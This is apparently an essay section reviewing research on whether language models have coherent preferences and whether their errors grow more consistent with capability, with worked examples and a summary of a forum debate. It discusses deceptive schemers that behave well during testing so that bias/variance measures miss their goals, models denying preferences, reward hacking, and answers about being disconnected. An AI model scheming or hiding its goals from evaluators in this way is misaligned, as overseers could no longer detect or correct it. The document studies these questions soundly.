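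Yudkowsky thinks an agent can become coherent without a central mechanism to enforce this. In a passage that *Agency and Coherence* reproduces, he imagines an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, losing an apple overall. Training that removes this loss makes the separate parts of the agent fit together a little better. After enough corrections like this, the parts will mostly act consistently with one another, although nothing inside the agent checks that they do. He compares this to a long calculation, which can stay correct throughout because each step follows from the last.

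In a later debate, one participant argued that anything that carries out a complicated project, over a long time and in many different fields, has to direct all its actions at the same result and can't keep changing its goal. AI companies are trying hard to build systems that can do long tasks, so in effect they are also trying to build systems that are coherent in this sense.

This seems right, but it applies to each task separately. Suppose a company uses one model to negotiate for a buyer in the morning and for a seller in the afternoon. The model may pursue its client's interests with no wasted moves in each negotiation, but over the day it tries both to lower prices and to raise them. No utility function about prices alone fits both sessions. We could say that the model's real goal is to do what its current user asks, but then what it does with prices depends entirely on the user. The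 sceptic in that debate accepted that a system carrying out a long task may become coherent, but doubted that this would give the underlying model goals of its own.

Yudkowsky expects coherence to spread beyond the tasks that produced it. In his dialogue with Ngo, he said that the human brain is large but its coherence is simple, and that simple patterns generalise widely. Ngo thought that human goal-seeking works in new environments only because people can reflect on it, or because those environments resemble the ones it evolved in. When Ngo asked whether the successes of economics were good evidence for expected utility theory, Yudkowsky replied that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence.

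The Apollo programme shows that evolution produced minds that could pursue a very long and unfamiliar task. But if the engineers were like most people, they would have made the inconsistent choices described by the Allais paradox. Getting to the Moon required them to be consistent about that goal, but apparently not about everything else.

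## Do current models choose as if they had one consistent set of preferences?

The most direct way to test whether a language model has consistent preferences is to ask it repeatedly which of two outcomes it prefers and check whether the answers fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and had each model choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options to estimate how often the model prefers one outcome to the other.

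They then looked for a utility function that could explain the answers. Since a model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way, they treated each utility as random, following a bell curve. If outcome $x$ has an average utility of $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$, and outcome $y$ has $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y^2$, the choice between them depends on

$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

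The probability that the model prefers $x$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1.5, and both variances are 0.5, then $z$ is 0.5 and the model should choose the first about 69% of the time.

The formula could fit poorly, because it has only 1,000 adjustable numbers and 500 outcomes make nearly 125,000 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues fitted it to some of each model's answers and tested it on others, and it predicted the answers of larger models better. They also looked for circular preferences among randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of these sets, but the largest models had them in less than 1%.

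The larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. The utility they gave to a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was nearer to the average of the utilities they gave to its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is a clear tendency, but an ideal agent would always name that option.

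Some of the preferences were ones nobody would have chosen to give a model. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues write that the same model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly. They conclude that value systems have emerged in AI systems "in a meaningful sense".

### Wording and order

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the fitted utilities depend on how the questions are asked, using GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors and relabelled the options. The utilities from all these versions were strongly correlated, and they changed little when the questions came after a long, unrelated software engineering problem.

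The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 it took the money in either order, and with $1,000 it took the car. Mazeika and colleagues infer that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference in a forced choice. They therefore average over both orders, so that such cases count as 50–50, and the fitted utilities then predict the model's other choices much better.

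This is a reasonable interpretation, but Thornley's preferential gaps, which no expected utility maximiser can have, would produce the same answers. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it ought to prefer $3,100 to the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, it would have a gap, which averaging would wrongly record as indifference. The jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is too big to distinguish a gap from indifference.

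Averaging also makes a model look more consistent than it is when someone asks only once. If a person offers GPT-4o the money or the car, it will give a definite answer that depends on which one they mentioned first.

### Making an option better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. They ask whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, if a model prefers $A$ to $B$, it should normally also prefer an improved version of $A$ to $B$.

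Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a "ladder" of seven rungs. People revised some of the ladders, and another model, GPT-5.5, checked that the rungs were in the right order. This left 100 ladders. The researchers then asked each model they tested to compare every rung with 30 other statements, 20 times each, which took about 420,000 questions per model.

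A model passes for a given ladder and comparison statement if it never chooses a higher rung less often than a lower one. These are the percentages of passes for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

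Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent language models are, and that coherence doesn't appear to emerge from capability.

The scores look worse than they are because a single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. A model that got each of the six steps right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 74% of the time, which is about the rate GPT-5.4 Mini achieved with reasoning. The test can also be too easy, because a model passes if it chooses every rung equally often. And if a model really preferred a rung that GPT-5.5 ranked lower, the test would count this as incoherence.

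So the results are compatible with very few circular preferences among 500 unrelated outcomes, because most pairs of unrelated outcomes, such as an asteroid impact and a kayak, are easy to rank. Outcomes on a ladder are much closer together, so a model has to be more precise to keep them in order.

The disagreement about scale is harder to resolve. Mazeika and colleagues compared models from half a billion parameters up to the leading ones of 2024, while the table covers three versions of one much newer model. Coherence might rise steeply among weak models and then level off. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It repeats the procedure from *Utility Engineering* with seven newer models and four narrower sets of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the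 choices left out of the fitting. The figure was 93.6% for Qwen3.5 9B, the smallest model whose size is clear from its name, so bigger models had little room to do better.

### Choosing a portfolio in one word

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested 12 models on a much narrower choice, between investment portfolios that each had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The model had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so it had no chance to reason first.

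For seven of the models they could also see what lay behind the choice. Before a language model produces a token, it gives every possible token $i$ a score $u_i$, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to model people who choose the option with the highest utility plus random noise. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the logits for "A" and "B" as the utilities of the two portfolios. For the other five models, whose logits are mostly hidden, they estimated the probabilities mainly by asking the same question repeatedly.

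Every model that generates text in this way fits the formula, whatever it says, so the fit alone tells us no more than Shah's utility function for a twitching robot. The real question is whether a portfolio keeps the same utility when it appears in a different menu. Buchanan and Foster ran six tests, scored from 0 to 1:

- Completeness is the probability that the model gives one of the permitted answers. Eleven of the models scored above 0.9, and Llama 3.1 (70B) scored 0.758.
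- Monotonicity requires the model to favour a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk. All 12 scored 1.
- Continuity requires that if one portfolio gradually changes into another, and the model ranks them on opposite sides of a third, there is a point where it is indifferent to the third. All 12 scored 1 here too.
- Transitivity means that preferences don't run in a circle. Eleven models scored at least 0.957, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.
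- Reflexivity requires the model to treat two identical portfolios alike. Nine of the 12 scored below 0.1, which means they chose one label at least 95% of the time.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, leaves the odds between those two unchanged. Scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920.

A poor score of 0.5 on the last test means that an option nobody should want changed the model's odds of choosing one portfolio over another by a factor of three. For example, if the odds of choosing A over B fell from 9:1 to 3:1, the model would still prefer A, but its probability of choosing A rather than B would fall from 90% to 75%. The lowest score, for Google's Gemma 4, corresponds to a factor of about 15. So the models' rankings were fairly stable even though the strength of their preferences changed.

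Buchanan and Foster consider the failure of reflexivity harmless, because it makes no difference which of two identical portfolios the model picks. Before scoring monotonicity, continuity, transitivity and independence, they averaged over both orders to remove the effect of position, as Mazeika and colleagues had. Position could still decide a single choice between two portfolios that are different but about equally attractive.

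All 12 models were averse to risk, by amounts that varied nearly fourfold. Buchanan and Foster estimated this with the utility function

$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return in per cent, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\beta$ the aversion to risk. Compare a portfolio that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30% and one that returns 14% with a standard deviation of 45%. With the lowest estimate of $\beta$, 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B), the riskier portfolio is slightly better. With the highest, 0.0114 for Ministral 3, the safer one is much better. Two models can therefore be equally consistent and still give an investor opposite advice. Buchanan and Foster also showed that they could train a model to have whatever level of risk aversion they specified.

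### Reasoning and emotion

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. (One of these, independence, concerns mixing two lotteries with a third, and is different from independence of irrelevant alternatives.) Across several families and sizes of model, those that reasoned before answering satisfied the conditions more often than those that didn't. Tak and colleagues write that models without reasoning often fail "even basic rationality requirements", and consider it unfounded to use them for economic decisions.

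This seems to contradict Buchanan and Foster, whose models were almost perfectly transitive without any chance to reason, but the difference may come from how the two studies tested models. Buchanan and Foster's models only compared portfolios described by two numbers each, in a fixed format, and the study averaged out position effects. Some of Tak and colleagues' questions gave only loose guidance about what to aim for, which the model had to interpret. A model may well be good at judging portfolios without reasoning and still need to reason to be consistent across less familiar questions.

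Tak and colleagues ran their detailed tests on a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B. When it chose between a certain sum and a gamble, it nearly always took whichever paid more on average. An agent that did this with any sum of money would avoid the inconsistency in the Allais paradox, because it would take the chance of $5 million both times. In this respect the model was closer to an expected utility maximiser than most people are. But it may just have been doing the calculation that textbooks recommend, which wouldn't show that it cares about money.

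The same model strongly preferred a gamble with known 50–50 odds to one with unknown odds. That could be consistent if it thought the unknown gamble was less than 50% likely to win. But if it also preferred the known odds when the prize was for the opposite result, it would have to think that both results of the unknown gamble were less than 50% likely, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

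Tak and colleagues then tried to induce emotions in the model. When the prompt told it to feel even mildly afraid, it never gambled, however good the gamble was. When the prompt told it to be angry, it gambled more, even where the gamble paid less on average. Adding a pattern associated with an emotion to the network's internal activity had smaller and less reliable effects. Both methods made the model's choices only modestly less consistent.

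So the model may have one fairly consistent set of preferences when frightened and a different one when neutral. An idealised agent can change its choices when it learns something new about the world, but its utility function stays fixed. A sentence in the prompt was enough to change the utility function that best described this model, so we would need to know the prompt as well as the model to predict its choices.

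### A mug, a pen and an amount of money

Suppose a model says that a mug is worth $10 and a pen is worth $4. If somebody then asks how much money it would want for swapping the mug for the pen, it should say $6, the difference between them. Suppose it says $9. A utility function with values $m$ for the mug and $p$ for the pen would have to satisfy

$$m=10,\qquad p=4,\qquad m-p=9$$

and no two numbers do. The closest fit, by least squares, is $m=11$ and $p=3$, which makes the difference 8 and leaves each of the three answers off by $1.

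The model prefers the mug in all of these answers, so a test of rankings would miss the inconsistency, which is only in the amounts. This inconsistency can still affect a decision. If the mug costs $7.50 more than the pen, the separate valuations imply that the pen is the better buy, because the mug is worth only $6 more, but the swap price implies that the mug is the better buy.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran this test on six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using flights, apartments and hotel rooms instead of mugs and pens. They gave the model a short description of what a user wanted, then asked how much the user would pay for one item, or how much the price of one offer would have to change for the user to be indifferent between it and another. They asked each model 300 questions, repeating each question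 15 times, and compared the average answers so that random variation between attempts couldn't explain a lasting difference.

The questions formed nine groups, one for each combination of a user description and a kind of item. For five of the models, no utility function fitted the answers in any group. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of four groups. Even with the best-fitting utility function, the typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 19% and 45% for hotel rooms. (The hotel questions had a different design, so the comparison isn't a fair one.)

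Ford and colleagues also compared 48 pairs of offers individually. Depending on the model, the separate valuations and the swap price differed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of the pairs, but the two measures clearly implied opposite preferences in only 2% to 12.5%. The models were also somewhat inconsistent when the same change was made in two steps instead of one, though this varied a lot between models.

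These results are much worse than the rankings, mainly because the test is much harder. A ranking only requires the right order, but amounts of money also require judging how much better one thing is than another. Buchanan and Foster found another form of this weakness when a useless third portfolio changed the strength of a preference without reversing it. Consistent amounts may also be easier to get indirectly. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms at various prices and calculated from the choices what each feature was worth.

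There are other reasons to be careful with Ford and colleagues' conclusion. The models were estimating what somebody else would pay, and a model can do this badly even if its own preferences are consistent. The test also assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the user, which is doubtful for somebody who can barely afford the rent. Finally, people also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and nobody has put these questions to people to see whether the models are less consistent.

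### Stated preferences and actions

Nearly all of these experiments measure how close models come to idealised agents in behaviour, and only in answers to questions. They provide little evidence about performance, because there is usually no correct answer to compare with. *Utility Engineering* offers some evidence about structure. Mazeika and colleagues trained a linear formula to estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity. For larger models, these estimates predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. This suggests that the network contains information about the ranking. It doesn't show that the network keeps its goals separate from its planning, or that it uses the ranking for anything except answering such questions.

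Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models act on their stated preferences. They asked the seven models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others low. Other language models then judged the entries without knowing which outcome each was competing to fund.

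The entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea to try hard, the entries won 76.8% of the time, so the models could write better and the judges could tell the difference. Offering to fund something harmful made the entries worse.

Unless the models didn't believe in the sponsor, the result is good evidence that they weren't trying to bring about the outcomes they claimed to prefer, at least in this kind of work. A perfectly rational agent might also write equally well for both outcomes. If it didn't mind the effort and would rather save some lives than none, it should do its best even for the people it ranks lowest. But then a plea to try hard would have made no difference, because the agent would already have been trying as hard as it could.

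Preferences estimated from simple one-off questions also did not directly carry over to strategic games in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), although different preferences sometimes favoured the same move. But there is some evidence that preferences do carry over to behaviour. In *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models persisted with a task that would lead to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had little or no clear effect on how well they did a task.

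Persistence is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether a model pursues goals over time. The others mostly ask a model separate questions, with no memory of its earlier answers, or ask for a single piece of writing. A model could pass every such test of consistency and still drop its goal halfway through a month's work, or fail many of them and still pursue an assigned goal very effectively, as the model that negotiates for a buyer and then for a seller might.

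One result in *Utility Engineering* even suggests that consistent answers at one moment could lead to inconsistent plans. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums after delays of up to five years. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which a sum $A$ after a delay of $D$ months is worth

$$\frac{A}{1+kD}$$

for some constant $k$. This formula fitted more capable models better than it fitted weaker ones.

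People also tend to discount the future in this way, and it can make them change their minds. Suppose $k=1$ and an agent can have either $1,000 in twelve months or $1,500 in thirteen. These are worth about $77 and $107 to it today, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. Twelve months later, the $1,000 is available immediately and the $1,500 is worth only $750 to it, so it takes the $1,000. With exponential discounting, where value falls by the same percentage every month, the agent would have kept to its plan. Mazeika and colleagues only offered choices that included money now, so they didn't observe a reversal like this, but an agent that always discounted the future in this way would keep abandoning its long-term plans.

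## Do the errors of more capable models become more consistent?

An AI system that goes wrong may do the same wrong thing every time, as if it were pursuing a goal nobody intended, or it may do something different on each attempt. The best-known arguments about existential danger from AI concern a system that steadily pursues the wrong goal. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google Brain, suggested that agents tend to behave less coherently as they become more intelligent, so very intelligent systems are unlikely to be this steady. He called this the "hot mess theory of intelligence". Like DragonGod, he pointed to humans, who are highly intelligent but often sabotage their own plans.

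Sohl-Dickstein tested this with a small survey of 14 people. Four people each listed one kind of entity: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, or institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person both wrote a list and ranked the entries.) Those ranking coherence were asked to consider how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the participants his hypothesis.

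Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entries that one group judged more intelligent were generally those the other group judged less coherent. At the same level of intelligence, the AI models were judged far less coherent than the living creatures.

This is very weak evidence about AI. The rankers all knew Sohl-Dickstein and had similar scientific backgrounds, and he called the survey a pilot. They mostly agreed about intelligence but differed greatly about coherence, perhaps because the instructions combined several questions. For example, a large company pursues too many goals for a simple utility function to describe it, but it doesn't necessarily undermine itself. People may also struggle to see what a clever entity is trying to do. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones, and only seem less so because we understand fewer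 of their actions.

He wanted to replace these opinions with measurements, and in a footnote to his post he suggested dividing an AI system's errors into bias and variance.

### Dividing an error in two

Sohl-Dickstein later joined Anthropic, where he worked on such measurements with Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave a model the same task many times and compared its answers with the right one. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer, and variance is how widely the separate answers scatter around their average. They define

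$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose model A has a squared bias of 0.15 and a variance of 0.05, and model B has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03. Their total errors are 0.20 and 0.04, so B's error is a fifth of A's. But variance accounts for 75% of B's error and 25% of A's, so B's error-incoherence is three times as high. This happens even though B's answers vary less than A's, because the difference in squared bias is proportionally much larger than the difference in variance.

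The measure has a particularly simple meaning for programming tasks, where Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests a model's code passed. If the model passes a test with probability $p$, then

$$\text{error}=1-p,\qquad\text{bias}^2=(1-p)^2,\qquad\text{variance}=p(1-p)$$

and dividing the variance by the error leaves $p$. Over many tests, error-incoherence is in effect the chance that the model would pass if it retried a test it had just failed. It is 0 if the model fails the same tests every time, and close to 1 if nearly all its failures are bad luck.

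For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the measure uses the probabilities a model gives to the options. The error is the average of $-\ln q$ over the attempts, where $q$ is the probability given to the right option. The bias term is $-\ln\bar q$, where $\bar q$ is the right option's average probability, found by taking the geometric mean of each option's probability across attempts and rescaling the means to add up to one. The rest of the error is variance. For example, if there are two options and a model gives the right one 90% on one attempt and 10% on the next, the error is about 1.20. Since $\bar q$ is 50%, the bias term is 0.69, and the remaining 0.51 is variance, or 42% of the error.

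A model that assigned a probability of 50% every time would also have a bias term of 0.69, but no variance. Its error-incoherence would be zero, the same as for a model that consistently pursued a wrong answer, even though it was only unsure each time.

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks were difficult science questions (the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge questions (MMLU), real software problems (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. In most experiments they collected at least 30 answers to each question. For science and general knowledge, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and collected three answers to each question with each set.

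Some answers varied a great deal. When researchers asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between the two options on almost every attempt. But they chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

### Longer reasoning

Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, rises with the length of a model's reasoning. They sorted questions by how long each model reasoned about them on average, and software problems by how many actions it took. The rise held across the models and kinds of task. For Qwen3 on GPQA, it was almost the same at every model size, even though the larger models did better.

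Harder tasks could have made models' failures more consistent. If a software problem is far beyond a model's ability, the model will fail every time, and its error-incoherence will be 0. The opposite result therefore doesn't follow merely from models making more mistakes on harder tasks, though one commenter thought this made it trivially obvious.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a long sequence of steps unless something corrects it. That is true, but bias can build up faster. Suppose an agent goes off course by $d$ in the same direction at every step, and also makes a random error with variance $s^2$ that is independent of the others. After $n$ steps without correction,

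$$\text{bias}^2=n^2d^2,\qquad\text{variance}=ns^2$$

If $d$ and $s^2$ are both 0.01, variance makes up 91% of the error after 10 steps, 50% after 100 and only 9% after 1,000. So if the models had been drifting steadily towards a wrong goal, we would expect bias to make up a larger share of the error on longer tasks. The opposite result suggests that there was no such drift, or that it was too weak to matter on tasks of these lengths.

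Sorting by reasoning length also sorts by difficulty, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. To separate the two, they split the 30 or so attempts at each question into a longer-reasoning half and a shorter-reasoning half. The halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence.

That doesn't prove that long reasoning makes models inconsistent. Another reader pointed out that for many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers than a short one, whichever model is answering. A model may also reason for longer when it's confused, and the confusion may make its answers erratic.

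A further experiment supports the idea that long reasoning is mostly a symptom of error-incoherence rather than a cause. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a bigger reasoning budget, performance improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning by itself made answers erratic, error-incoherence should have risen. However, the companies don't publish how these budgets work, and a bigger budget may also help a model notice and correct its mistakes.

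### Larger models

The effect of model size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, which share the same basic design, and grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. On the easy questions, where it reasoned briefly, larger models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 models gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

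Larger models were more accurate in every group. On the hardest questions, their bias shrank faster than their variance. For example, suppose squared bias and variance both start at 0.08, and each tenfold increase in size divides squared bias by four and variance by two. The total error falls from 0.16 to 0.06 and then to 0.025, while error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67% and then to 80%. The answers become more consistent each time, but a growing share of the remaining error is due to chance.

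Mistakes in the official answers may explain why error-incoherence falls on easy questions. The calculation assumes that every official answer is right, so if one is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will appear to make a perfectly consistent error. As models improve, such questions will make up more of their measured errors, and error-incoherence will fall even if the models' real errors are no more consistent.

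### A network that imitates an optimiser

These benchmarks can't show whether models learn to pursue goals effectively before they learn the right goal. To study this, Hägele and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that looks for the lowest point of a mathematical function by repeatedly taking a small step downhill. They recorded 20,000 descents in four dimensions and trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict each step from the current position. They then let each network take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

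Larger networks could follow the optimiser's path for longer and ended up nearer the lowest point. As networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. This would be good news if it were also true of advanced AI, because a system would have the right goal by the time it could pursue any goal very effectively.

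The experiment is weak evidence for that. The networks always took the step they assigned the highest probability, so repeating an attempt from the same starting point would have given the same result, and the variance is between different starting points. Suppose the starting points were spread evenly around the lowest point, and a network always stopped exactly halfway to it. The average of its final positions would be the lowest point, so all its error would count as variance and none as bias, even though its behaviour would be perfectly regular.

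*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical post on LessWrong, raises a related problem. A small network that can't follow the path has a high bias because it lacks ability, not because it is trying to reach some other point. So a larger network's lower bias may only reflect greater ability, and may not be evidence about how networks acquire goals.

### Averaging many attempts

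People can reduce variance without changing the model by averaging several of its answers. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, averaging $E$ answers divided the variance by $E$ and left the bias unchanged.

For model B in the earlier example, averaging three answers would reduce the variance from 0.03 to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 75% to 50%. Averaging 32 answers would reduce error-incoherence to about 9%. The same model's errors can therefore be mostly inconsistent or mostly consistent, depending on how many of its answers people average.

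Averaging is harder when a system acts in the world, because it usually can't undo its actions and try again. But several copies could still vote on an action before any copy takes it. The paper's prediction that long tasks will produce inconsistent failures applies mainly to systems without this kind of correction. Companies have a reason to add it if it makes their products more reliable.

### What the result implies for danger

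Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry instead, and the plant melts down.

They make an important exception for systems trained on the wrong objective. Improving such a system will make it pursue that objective more faithfully. Both its variance and the difference between its behaviour and its training objective may shrink. Most of the remaining error would then be bias, because the training objective differs from what people wanted. They therefore want relatively more research on badly chosen objectives and on reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

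The critical post's main objection is that error-incoherence isn't incoherence in the ordinary sense. In the post's example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. More than 99.9% of its error is variance, but the error is tiny, and the percentage is no reason to think the model couldn't pursue goals contrary to ours. By this measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

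One of the paper's authors accepted the point about the broken model. They replied that the other model would still leave people much better off, because if it pursued a goal it hadn't been trained to pursue, that goal would vary between copies and over time.

This reply goes beyond what they measured. Suppose a model attempts something catastrophic in one run out of 30 and behaves perfectly in the other 29. By the formula for software tests, its error-incoherence is 29/30, or about 97%. But in that one run it might plan carefully and pursue its aim throughout. Another reply from the paper's side acknowledged that they had studied only consistency between attempts, not whether a model's errors within a single attempt fit together. The second question matters more if one successful attempt is enough to cause a catastrophe.

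The critic also complained that the paper leaves out deceptive schemers, models that behave well during testing so that they can pursue a different goal later. The author answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about the wrong outcome. That would be true once the schemer acted on its goal. During testing, though, it would give the answers people wanted, apart from ordinary mistakes, so neither bias nor variance would reveal the goal.

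Another commenter pointed out that acting unpredictably is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random, so its moves vary from game to game. This doesn't affect the paper's results on questions with one right answer, but it makes the measure a poor guide to agents that compete with others.

The dispute about scale was partly over emphasis. The paper's abstract states that larger and more capable models were more incoherent "in several settings". The critic replied that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. With Gemma 3, it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. (The critic softened an originally stronger claim after a commenter, David Johnston, objected.) The paper's author answered that two of the three main comparisons showed a clear rise, but those two were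 the 2023 survey and the networks that imitated an optimiser. The third, which used ordinary language models, gave mixed results, so the critic seems to be right about the emphasis.

Hägele and colleagues revised the paper and a blog post about it. They now use "error-incoherence" in much of the paper, and make clear in the post that they are describing errors and not behaviour in general. They originally claimed in the post that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence", but now claim only that it doesn't imply more coherent errors. In the revised post, they also warn that the method needs tasks with a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended goals. One author apologised for the original post, which they had written much more hastily than the paper. The group still predicts in the paper that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably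 not correspond to the pursuit of any stable goal.

### Does capability generalise further than alignment?

Johnston defended the measure with an argument that isn't in the paper. A common worry in AI safety is that capability will generalise further than alignment. On this view, a system will at some point become good at achieving nearly anything, in situations unlike its training, but its training won't have fixed its goals very precisely.

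If that is right, Johnston argued, its failures should mostly be consistent. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal will usually take the best action for that goal, so it will do much the same thing each time. His example was an agent trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still ran competently to the right. A system that adopted a new goal at random every day would keep undoing its own work, so it's hard to see how it could be very capable over long periods.

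If capability doesn't generalise further than alignment, a system in an unfamiliar situation is more likely to be confused than to pursue the wrong goal competently, and nothing would make its errors consistent. So if failures turn out to be mostly variance, that is some evidence against the worry that capability does generalise further. Johnston considered it extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI, but was glad that somebody had found a way to study the question at all.

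The critic wasn't persuaded, and expected both bias and variance to fall as models improve, but wasn't confident about which would fall faster. It seemed to the critic that a model could be a deceptive schemer whichever fell faster.

Johnston's argument seems sound, but these experiments could hardly have produced a different result. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no significant mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. In the video game, the wrong goal became visible only when somebody moved the coin. GPQA includes no comparable change. Its intended goal is to answer science questions correctly, and a model has little reason to pursue anything else.

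Mostly inconsistent errors on ordinary benchmarks are only weak evidence about whether capability generalises further than alignment. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it does, and expects such errors with 70% probability if it does and 80% if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing these errors should lower the 50% to about 47%. If researchers used tasks where two goals led to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in the test, the two probabilities would differ much more, and the results would change the estimate more.

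Another forum post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that a model's answers may vary because it loses track of an instruction it read much earlier, never looks for information it needs, or has all the information and still weighs it badly. The post predicts that forgetting explains most of the inconsistency in long tasks. Somebody could test this by repeating the instruction just before the model decides and checking whether the error disappears. The post reports no results, but if the prediction is right, engineers could make models much more consistent by improving their memory, without changing their goals.

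### Closeness to the ideal

Error-incoherence is undefined for an agent that never makes an error, because the formula would divide zero by zero. As a real system approached perfection, its error-incoherence could rise if it lost its bias first, or fall if it lost its variance first. Error-incoherence therefore doesn't measure how close a system is to an idealised agent.

Total error is some evidence of closeness in performance, at least on these tasks, and it fell as models grew. Variance alone is more relevant to closeness in behaviour. An agent with fixed beliefs and a single utility function should choose the same way each time it faces the same options, unless it is indifferent or has a reason to randomise. Sonnet 4 fails to do this when it keeps changing its answer about being disconnected. But the tests of preferences compare answers to different questions, and a model can answer each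 question the same way every time and still have circular preferences.

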